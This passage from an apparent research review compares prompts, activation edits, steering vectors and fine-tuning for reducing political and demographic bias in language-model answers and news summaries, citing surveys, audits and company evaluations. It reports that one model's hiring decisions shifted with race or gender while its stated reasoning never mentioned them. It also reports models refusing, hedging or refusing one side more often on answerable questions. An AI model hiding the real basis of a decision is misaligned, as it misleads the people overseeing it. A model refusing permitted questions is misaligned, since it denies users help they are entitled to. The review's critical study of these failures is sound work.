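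The main evidence for step 3 is a prediction test. The researchers used the change in the probe's readings between two rounds of the same conversation to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, and were right 83 per cent of the time. But uncertainty generally falls as the rounds go on, so a predictor based only on which round came later might do nearly as well. The researchers leave the question of cause to future work.

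Their own experiment contradicts their further claim that the active concept is irreversible. When they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the reading immediately became more toxic, despite the earlier moral instructions. The concept is stable only while the instructions stay consistent.

Convergence is still useful to know about, because it means a long loop often wastes money. But a text can stop changing while it is still unfair, and none of the six tasks involved balancing political views. All three studies come from one group and rely heavily on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to current systems.

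### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Researchers can also edit the directions they read inside a model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared such edits with prompts on a hiring task. Each model read a CV and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers varied the candidate's apparent race and gender, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates.

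Researchers wrote four anti-bias prompts, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a simple task description, all four open models showed a racial gap of 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same anti-bias prompts, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

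In every case, the bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The anti-bias prompts may have caused some of this gap by over-correcting, as Ganguli and colleagues found with law school admissions. The realistic tests always included one of these prompts, so they show that bias remained but not whether the prompts reduced or increased it.

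For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

The internal edit works in three steps. First, the researchers average a model's activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and take the difference as the direction for race, after some rescaling. Second, they find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Third, as the model reads a CV, software moves every activation to the midpoint:

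v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. If the groups average 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, so an activation at 2.6 moves by 1.6 to reach 1. The parts of the activation perpendicular to *u* stay the same. The software does this for race and gender at every layer.

| | Simple task with prompt | Realistic task with prompt | Realistic task with prompt and edit |
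|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, Mistral Small 24B | 2 points | 11 points | below 2.5 points |

The edit kept the gap below 2.5 points in all the open models and settings tested. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented texts. It lowered scores on MMLU, a knowledge test used here to measure general ability, by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

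This is the best evidence that an internal edit can succeed where a prompt fails. But a hiring decision should ignore race, while a political summary has to keep track of who is on the left and who is on the right, so moving every activation to the midpoint could make the summary less accurate.

### Why sentiment toward people resists prompts

On FairNews, none of the four prompts did much to preserve the sources' sentiment toward the people they mentioned. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because models store such sentiment "deeply within model representations as linear directions", which prompts cannot affect. They cite earlier work on how models represent sentiment but did not test the idea on the models in their study.

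Even if a model stores something as a direction, a prompt can still affect it, because activations depend on every earlier token, including the instruction. Race and gender correspond to directions in the models that Karvonen and Marks edited, yet prompts alone kept the gaps between groups small in their simple tests.

A simpler explanation is that only the source-label prompt included a request to preserve sentiment, and its other request, for a neutral tone, worked against that. The measure may also be too noisy to show a small improvement.

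An experiment could separate these explanations, because all the FairNews models have public weights. Researchers would first build a probe for sentiment toward a named person, then summarise the same events under four conditions:

- the baseline prompt
- a prompt that asks the model to note how the articles portray each main person and to keep that portrayal, with no request for a neutral tone
- the baseline prompt with an edit that moves the sentiment reading toward its level in the sources
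- the baseline prompt with an equally large edit in a random direction, as a control.

If the specific prompt brings the summary's sentiment closer to the sources, the original prompts were the problem. If that prompt changes neither the probe's reading nor the summary, but the sentiment edit works and the random edit does not, Huang and colleagues are probably right. If nothing works, the model may be losing the information as it condenses the articles, or the measure may be too crude. People should rate some of the summaries to rule out a fault in the classifier.

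### Steering political answers

Political slant is harder to correct by editing a model's internals than racial bias in hiring decisions. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) turned the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views, into pairs of opposing prompts. It ran these through DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B and trained a classifier to separate the two sides' activations. It then added the resulting direction, called a steering vector, to each model's activations as the model wrote.

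Combining vectors from five layers cut measured bias on social issues by about 50 per cent in English, but cut bias on economic issues by less than 5 per cent. Vectors from single layers cut economic bias by up to 30 per cent and barely affected social bias. Nadeem and colleagues did not compare steering with a prompt instruction to be balanced, which might have worked as well.

The scoring is also crude. It counts words from short lists, such as "equality" and "justice" for progressive and "growth" and "competition" for economically right-wing. The sentence "Critics fear that competition will lower wages" would count as entirely right-wing, and an answer with none of the listed words would count as perfectly balanced. Steering may therefore have removed the listed words without removing the slant. Adding a fixed vector also pushes every answer the same way, including any that were already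 balanced, whereas the hiring edit moves each activation to a midpoint.

### Training on fairer summaries

Retraining changes a model's weights permanently. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) introduces FairPO, a form of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of texts to make the better one more likely.

To create a training pair, the model first summarises a set of reviews or tweets. The software finds which group of documents the summary covers most and which it covers least. It removes a tenth of the whole set, taken from the most-covered group, and the model writes a second summary. It then does the same with the least-covered group to get a third. The summary with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred text and the one with the worst becomes the rejected text. Training gives more weight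 to pairs that correct a tendency across the whole collection, such as regularly neglecting negative reviews.

The researchers compared FairPO with the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023. The table shows averages over product reviews and two sets of tweets. Both scores are in percentage points, and lower is fairer.

| Model | Equal Coverage: original | Prompt | FairPO | Coverage Parity: original | Prompt | FairPO |
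|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FairPO improved the fairness of single summaries by 12 to 21 per cent, while the prompt improved it by 6 to 9 per cent. Both made larger improvements in Coverage Parity, which measures bias across the whole collection. FairPO's lead in Coverage Parity comes mainly from the product reviews. On the tweets, the prompt scored better in four of six comparisons. For someone summarising political posts in bulk, training may therefore improve fairness little more than a good prompt does.

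FairPO may do more than the prompt for the quality of summaries. A judge model compared each summary with the original model's version for factual accuracy. Summaries written with the prompt lost more often than they won, by 24 percentage points for Llama, 6 for Mistral and 51 for Gemma. FairPO's summaries won more often than they lost, by 3 to 9 points. People did not check this result. They compared FairPO only with a standard form of preference tuning, and found FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and less fair in nine.

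### Training against political slant

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat opposing political subjects alike. Their test contains 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and 1,000 paired requests, such as requests to argue that each subject is good or bad. Sentiment Consistency measures how similar the two replies are in tone and framing. Helpfulness Consistency is the average of the replies' separate helpfulness scores, so despite its name it does not compare the two sides.

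For training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on each topic. It then scored the model's replies, giving the highest scores to those midway between the two examples. The software multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive reply received a low reward even if it was balanced. On other training prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For comparison, they tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its chat product. GPT-5.5 scored all the replies.

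| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 51.8 |
| with system prompt | 50.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 36.3 |
| with consistency training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |

The system prompt made Claude's tone more even but its replies less helpful, whereas training improved Qwen's scores on both measures. These results aren't directly comparable because the models differ and Claude had already been trained for political even-handedness. Giving Qwen the same system prompt without the training would show how much of the gain requires changing the weights.

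Some of Claude's lost helpfulness may also be deliberate. The test uses requests for one-sided arguments, and its scoring penalises hedging and caveats. A reader who wants a balanced account might welcome those caveats.

The trained model's score also rose from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's set of paired political requests, a test it had not been trained for. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90. The training moved the model's own policy preferences closer to the centre, although the researchers had aimed to change only its tone and helpfulness. What counts as balanced still depends on Gemini's examples. If its left-leaning examples are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint will lean right, and the model will learn to treat that slant as neutral.

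## Readers' ratings and audits of deployed products

Most of the political tests so far used a classifier or another language model to judge balance, and readers may disagree with those judgments. Two large surveys asked Americans to rate political answers, including answers that models wrote when instructed to be neutral or balanced. Other researchers have tested finished products, where a company's hidden prompt, training and other software all affect the output at once.

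### Whether readers notice a neutral answer

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies questions on 30 disputed topics, such as the death penalty and school vouchers. They showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements about which answers were slanted and in which direction.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the two groups largely agreed on its direction. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven.

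Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, although it advertises unbiased output. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two of the models, where negative numbers mean a lean toward Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17 and leaned toward Democrats on 27 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and leaned toward Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21.

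The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the resulting answers less slanted and rated their quality higher. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) calls the fall in perceived left-leaning slant significant, "particularly among Republicans", meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance. The lab didn't give the size of the fall in its announcement. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

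It is less clear what the readers were responding to. When told to be neutral about the death penalty, one of Google's models changed the content of its answer, setting out strong arguments on both sides and noting that the states remain divided. But neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", which a reader might take as signs of fairness regardless of the rest of the answer. Adding the same words to one-sided answers and having people rate them would show how much of the effect comes from tone.

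Readers' ratings also can't establish whether an answer is true. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and the topics in this survey mostly concern values rather than facts. Telling a model to be balanced could do more harm where one side is wrong. Hall recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that Google's Gemini was once asked whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and replied that it was up to each person to decide.

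### Approval from both sides of an issue

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the size of a prompt's effect in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They collected 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and had five models answer each one with minimal extra prompting. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The structured prompt for the balanced answer specified one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

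The 7,434 American participants first stated their own position on an issue. They then read one answer, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they approved of it. Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", so 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree". "Conservative" and "liberal" in the table refer to a person's position on the issue, not their party.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
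|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |

The structured prompt almost closed the gap. Approval rose by 0.08 on the conservative side and fell by 0.03 on the liberal side. Participants read each kind of answer about 3,700 times, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

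Grok's default answers had an equally small gap, but only because both sides were lukewarm about them. Stray and colleagues therefore require more than equal approval for neutrality. They first discard any answer if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less, and then count the remaining answer with the smallest gap as the most neutral. By this definition, the balanced answer was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer was the most neutral on more than three.

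People liked balanced answers, but they liked answers that took their own side even more. Balance lowered approval by an average of about 0.06 on each side, but Stray and colleagues found much larger losses on some issues, including 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on police funding. They attribute these losses to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

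Participants strongly disliked only 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 per cent of the default answers and 14 per cent of the one-sided ones. They praised the balanced answers for being clear and concise less often than they did the default ones, so the short format probably doesn't explain the balanced answers' success.

This is good evidence that a prompt can make political answers acceptable to more people, but it comes from one model, GPT-5.4, which had the widest gap by default. Claude Opus 4.6's default gap was half as wide, so the same prompt would have less to correct, and nobody has tested whether it would work there.

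### News summaries in AI browsers

Several web browsers can now summarise the page a user is reading. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) audits this feature in Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers' software opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in all three browsers and saved the 41,331 summaries. Five of the outlets lean left, five are centrist and five lean right.

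GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and labelled the stance toward each party as negative, neutral or positive. Xia and colleagues checked a sample of 25 articles and 75 summaries by hand. The labels were right in 80 per cent of cases for ideology, 92 per cent for stance toward Democrats and 82 per cent for stance toward Republicans.

On average, the three browsers produced less slanted summaries for 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning articles. They produced neutral summaries for 95 per cent of neutral articles.

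Each cell in the next table has two figures. The first is the percentage of slanted articles that received a more neutral summary, as reported by Xia and colleagues. The second is the net change in the number of texts with that label, calculated here from their published totals. The net change also counts summaries that added a slant their articles did not have.

| Label | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
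|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34 / −25 | 30 / −21 | 21 / −9 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53 / −48 | 28 / −14 | 19 / 0 |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37 / −16 | 38 / −17 | 30 / −5 |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37 / −33 | 33 / −25 | 30 / −22 |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53 / −44 | 40 / −22 | 31 / −14 |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24 / −20 | 24 / −19 | 20 / −15 |

The browsers differ more than the averages suggest. Edge almost halved the number of right-leaning texts. Comet softened 19 per cent of the right-leaning articles, but its summaries of about as many other articles leaned right, so the total hardly changed.

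All three browsers softened praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them, by the first figure. Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles to find out why. Praise tended to come through framing and selective quotation, which a summary easily drops, while criticism was often the substance of the article. That explanation fits Republicans better than Democrats, since the browsers softened praise and criticism of Democrats at similar rates. The researchers suggest that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans, which makes it easier to leave out.

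Labelling errors may be another cause. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article pro-Republican and then labels its summary correctly, the pair counts as a reduction in bias. Such errors probably make up a larger share of the articles labelled pro-Republican, because there were only a fifth as many of these as anti-Republican ones. In the net figures, errors in the other direction partly cancel them out. The net difference between praise and criticism of Republicans nearly disappears in Chrome (22 and 19 per cent) and Comet (14 and 15), but remains large in Edge (44 and 20).

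Another imbalance holds up on both figures. All three browsers softened criticism of Democrats more than criticism of Republicans.

The evidence of uneven treatment is therefore strongest for Edge, and its wording also suggests it. Comet's summary of one article said that it "argues" that blaming Trump was misleading, while Edge's said that it "discusses whether" Trump was responsible. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear, concise", but it used "neutral" instead for 6.6 per cent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 per cent of pro-Democratic ones.

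The direction of the shift also depended on the topic. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14 per cent received a left-leaning summary and 3 per cent a right-leaning one. On Israel and the Middle East, the summaries toned down 45 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones.

Emotional language changed more than political slant. Anger was lower in the summaries of 56 per cent of the articles that expressed it. Fear was lower in only 21 per cent, and it appeared in the summaries of 12 per cent of the articles that had none, often because the summary stated a threat bluntly and left out the context.

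Edge's stronger effect did not come with more factual errors. GPT-5.5 rated 88 per cent of the sentences in Edge's summaries as supported by the article, compared with 83 per cent for Comet and 77 per cent for Chrome. This check doesn't count omissions.

### Whether a prompt can take the credit

Xia and colleagues say their audit cannot identify what caused these changes. Microsoft, Google and Perplexity may instruct their models to summarise neutrally, or the models may have learned to do so in training. Summarising may also remove some slant by itself, because a short text has less room for adjectives and anecdotes.

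Edge occasionally promised a "neutral" summary, and the word appeared more than three times as often for pro-Republican articles as for pro-Democratic ones. A hidden instruction to be balanced would not explain this difference if it applied to every page. The model may be reacting to the articles themselves, whether or not it was instructed to watch for slant.

Shortening may not be the whole explanation, because in the FairNews results, summaries that models wrote with a baseline prompt were no more neutral in sentiment than their sources. The comparison is loose, because those models were older and each summary drew on several articles.

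If a company sells access to the model behind its browser, researchers could run a partial test by sending that model the same articles with a plain request for a summary and comparing the results with the browser's. Any difference would come from the browser's prompt and other software. The test would not show the effect of the model's training, because companies rarely release a version without that training.

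### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both published political evaluations in late 2025. Each company knows which prompts and training its products use, so it could measure their effects separately, but neither did so in its evaluation.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviours that the company now asks for in Claude's system prompt. Claude should use neutral terms, keep its opinions to itself, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms that the people who hold them would accept. Anthropic says that the system prompt "can make a substantial difference" but gives no scores comparing Claude with and without it.

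The evaluation used 1,350 of Anthropic's paired requests from opposing sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how evenly each model treated the two. Some of the models had a system prompt during the test and others did not:

| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | no |
| Grok 4 | 96 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | yes |
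| GPT-5 | 89 | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | yes |

The best-scoring model had no system prompt, which shows that a model can score well on this test through training alone. The worst-scoring model had one, but system prompts may still be useful, since the prompts differed and so did everything else about the models.

A model can also score high on even-handedness by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each party, so a high score doesn't mean that each reply is balanced. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its replies, more than any other model in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 per cent.

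OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks at single replies instead. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side more fully
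- refusing to answer without good reason.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. The older models had scored only 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the drop was roughly 0.03 or 0.04. Because the models themselves changed, this improvement is not evidence about the effect of prompts. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

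OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Few conversations are about politics, so the rate among replies in those conversations could be much higher.

Hall objects that in both cases the company used its own model to decide what counted as bias. He adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic repeated part of its grading with GPT-5, whose grades matched Claude's on 92 per cent of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed on only 85 per cent. However, models share many tendencies, so agreement between them does not prove that their grades are right.

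Grok is an example of how much the results depend on the method. Anthropic's test put Grok 4 near the top for even-handedness, but when Hall and his co-authors repeated their survey in late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. These findings can both be true because the two methods measured different things. The survey used neutral questions, which can reveal whether a model's answers lean to one side, while Anthropic's test compared how well a model helped people who had already taken a side. The survey is closer to the situation of someone who wants a balanced account of a dispute.

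OpenAI and Google have held the same rankings on quite different tests. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six leading models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, mostly to the left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases. The skew in the other models may partly reflect the *Post*'s 30-word limit on answers, which left little room for a second side.

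Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95 and 96 per cent for its latest models, according to Tokenfeed. With scores this high, any effect of a prompt would be hard to detect. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares models with and without the system prompt, but on 600 election-related requests that test for misuse rather than balance. The largest difference was two requests out of 300. The clearest comparison on political balance comes from outside the company. In their work on consistency training, Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's instructions made Claude Opus 4.7's tone more even but its replies less helpful.

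### Changed prompts and federal rules

Prompts can also make a product's politics worse. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and expressed other extreme views on X, Musk's social network. Hall blames hasty changes at xAI but does not say what the company changed. xAI blamed instructions given to Grok's account on X, not the underlying model. If xAI is right, a few lines of text overrode whatever the model had learned about avoiding such views. Readers still rated Grok as left-leaning in the survey later that summer, so a prompt can evidently produce extreme answers in one setting without changing a model's usual lean in others.

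Publishing system prompts would at least let outsiders see such changes, and US purchasing rules give companies a reason to do it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the AI models the government buys to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Three months later Axios reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

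The order tells the White House budget office to let vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The requirement covers any ideological judgements built into the model. Disclosure does not substitute for neutral answers, and a buyer cannot use the results above to predict a model's answers from its prompt.

A published prompt also applies only to the product it was written for. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, for example, are part of the prompt for its own Claude apps. Customers who build on Claude through the developer interface start without those instructions and may set up the model to reflect their own values.

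## What is lost: names, facts and real differences

A model can make a text look more balanced by leaving out information. "Critics objected to the plan" contains no loaded words and favours nobody, but it omits who objected and why. Most fairness scores do not measure that loss.

### Names missing from the FairNews summaries

Even without a balance prompt, the summaries of FairNews events kept few of the names in their sources. Entity Coverage is the share of source names that appear in a summary. For the four models on which Huang and colleagues compared prompts, it averaged 6.7 per cent for Llama 3 70B, 8.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B, 9.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 10.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

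The paper's main text says that coverage fell below the baseline in all three families, and argues that the prompts traded one form of bias for another. An appendix calls the effects on coverage small for every prompt. Both descriptions can be right. The full scale of the main chart covers only about four percentage points, so a line that drops by a quarter of the scale shows a loss of about one point. For an event with 74 names, that is less than one name. But a typical summary of that event would keep only six to eight names, so losing even one is noticeable.

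A loss of one point would probably be real, because the four baseline runs differed by only 0.1 points for Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 for the other two models. The charts therefore support the direction of the change but not its exact size, because Huang and colleagues publish no table of coverage under the prompts.

Huang and colleagues' two worked examples, both about Paul Manafort's jailing, show that the percentage of entities a summary keeps is a poor guide on its own. Which names it drops matters more. The sources name 74 entities. The summary that portrayed Robert Mueller negatively kept 8 of them (10.8 per cent), while the one that toned down Rudy Giuliani's quotation kept 13 (17.6 per cent). The researchers call the first summary oversimplified, yet 10.8 per cent is higher than the average for any of the 13 models.

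The summary with eight names includes Trump, Giuliani, Mueller and Manafort, but no Democratic critics and none of the institutions involved, such as the FBI. The summary with 13 names includes Adam Schiff, the Democrat who introduced a bill to deter Trump from pardoning people in the Russia investigation. The eight-name summary apparently mentions the bill without naming him. Without his name, readers can't look up his record or reasons, and the Democratic view becomes an anonymous objection to the views of two famous people.

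Entity Coverage can't show this imbalance because it gives every name the same weight. Researchers could help reveal it by using the FairNews labels to calculate coverage separately for names that appear only in left-leaning articles and only in right-leaning ones. If a summary kept one of 20 left-only names and five of 20 right-only names, its combined coverage would be 15 per cent, but the gap between the sides would be 20 percentage points.

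### Why a balance prompt might cost names

The simplest explanation is length, but it can't explain all the differences between models. Huang and colleagues limited each summary to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. Baseline summaries averaged from about 250 words for Gemma 3 1B to about 400 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B therefore wrote close to the maximum, yet it covered fewer names than Gemma 3 12B. Huang and colleagues report no lengths for the other prompts. The source-label prompt may well have produced shorter summaries because it called for a concise one, but the other three prompts did not.

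The model may also replace names with general nouns. "Business groups" sounds less partisan than "Lee Park of the restaurant association", especially if Park said something sharp. The model may cut quotations as well, because the balance instruction told it to distinguish facts from opinions. When it drops an opinion, it usually drops the speaker too.

Contrasts also take up space. The sentence "Supporters emphasise the benefits, while opponents stress the costs" uses nine words without naming anyone. If the summary is already near its length limit, those words take the place of other content.

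The published results can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to report the length of each summary and the number of names per 100 words. If that rate stayed the same, shorter text would explain the loss. If it fell, the model would be replacing names or using words for something else. The experiment also lacks a control prompt that is as long as the balance prompts but doesn't mention fairness. The most useful addition would be a balance prompt with one extra sentence asking the model to name the people whose views it reports. If that restored the names without worsening the other scores, the loss would be easy to avoid.

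### Summaries that share fewer words with their sources

Huang and colleagues also assessed quality with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. They had no human-written summaries, so they compared each model's summary with the source articles. The table shows the scores for articles in random order.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
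| Baseline | 0.356 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.341 |
| Balance instruction | 0.346 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.332 |
| Persona prompt | 0.348 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.327 |
| Structured prompt | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.368 | 0.334 |
| Source-label prompt | 0.333 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.303 |

The source-label prompt had the largest cost, lowering Gemma 3 12B's score by 0.032. The other prompts lowered it by 0.008 to 0.015.

The reported losses are almost identical across all nine Llama and Qwen models and all four article orders. The persona prompt, for example, lowered the score by 0.013 or 0.014 every time, and the source-label prompt by 0.037 or 0.038, although a single model's baseline score varied by up to 0.017 between orders. These figures should therefore not count as 36 separate confirmations. The Gemma results vary more. With Gemma 3 4B, the persona prompt lowered the score in two orders and raised it in the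 other two.

A lower ROUGE score does not necessarily mean a worse summary. If an article calls a senator "stubborn" and the summary leaves the word out, the prompt has worked as intended, but the score falls because the texts share one word fewer. Dropping Schiff's name has the same effect on the score. Huang and colleagues used AlignScore to check whether the baseline summaries were factually consistent with the articles, but they report only ROUGE for the balance prompts, so the effect of those prompts on accuracy is unknown. They may make summaries less accurate, as the fairness prompt in the FairPO study did compared with the original model, according to a judge model.

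### Refusals and hedging

A model can also avoid bias by not answering, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on some tasks in the dialect test. *DART* (2026), a study of questions about when groups should be treated differently, reports that 26.8 per cent of outputs were refusals or hedged replies that gave no usable answer. Researchers often drop such replies before calculating a score, so if a balance instruction leads a model to refuse the hardest questions, the remaining answers can look fairer even though users get less help.

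Models may refuse to argue one side of an issue more often than the other. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares how 11 models argue for and against positions on disputed topics. Refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for it by 2.86 to 1, mostly because of three models. The arguments against were also more hedged, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The study did not test balance prompts, but a prompt that makes a model more cautious could widen such gaps. Counting refusals separately for each side would show whether a prompt makes them more uneven.

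### When the evidence favours one side

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Suppose payroll records show that 40,000 workers in Governor Reyes's state earn less than $18 an hour, and one article quotes an official who says that hardly anyone does. "The two sides disagree about how many workers would benefit" is neutral in tone and gives each side equal space, but it hides the fact that the number is known from payroll records.

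When Stray and colleagues sorted participants' complaints about political answers, one category was "both sides can be right" framing where the evidence is unequal, and another was answers that present only one side. An instruction that reduces complaints about one-sidedness could therefore increase complaints about false balance.

None of the FairNews measures checks whether a claim is true. Equal Fairness even gives a summary a higher score for devoting a third of its space to a false claim, if the claim comes from one of the three leanings. The structured prompt carries some risk here because it asks the model to note alternative views that the text only implies. The source-label prompt is safer because it forbids evening out views or inventing missing ones. But it ties each view's share to its emphasis in the articles, so a mistake that five outlets repeat can still get a large share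 of the summary.

In their study of one-sided search results, Yang and colleagues used more careful wording. They told the model not to accept a conclusion just because a document was longer or more forceful, and to reflect disagreement if the question was "genuinely contested". The model still has to decide which questions are contested. Their experiment can't show how well it does this, because all the topics were disputed. Their score also treats a neutral answer as ideal, so a correct answer to a settled question would count as biased.

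A single sentence in a system prompt may be too general for this problem. The editorial standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which draw on interviews with senior experts, set different rules for factual questions, requests to argue a position, questions with false premises and questions about what someone should do. Under these standards, false equivalence between strong and weak evidence is a failure of neutrality. A summary could apply the same principle by giving equal space to the competing values in a dispute and plainly stating any facts that the sources establish.

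### Differences that a fair answer has to keep

No study of news summaries has measured how often a balance prompt causes false balance. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether models recognise differences between social groups when those differences matter. For example, American law allows a synagogue to consider only Reform Jews for executive director, so a model's answer is wrong if it rules out any role for religion in hiring.

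They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, and four concern values, such as whether an underrepresented group should get extra help to enter a profession. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them the same. There are two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

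contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between the groups in 600 of the 1,000 cases that call for it, but also distinguishes between them in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. If an instruction makes the model more cautious, those counts might fall to 300 and 50. Contextual awareness would rise to 0.86, but difference awareness would fall to 0.30.

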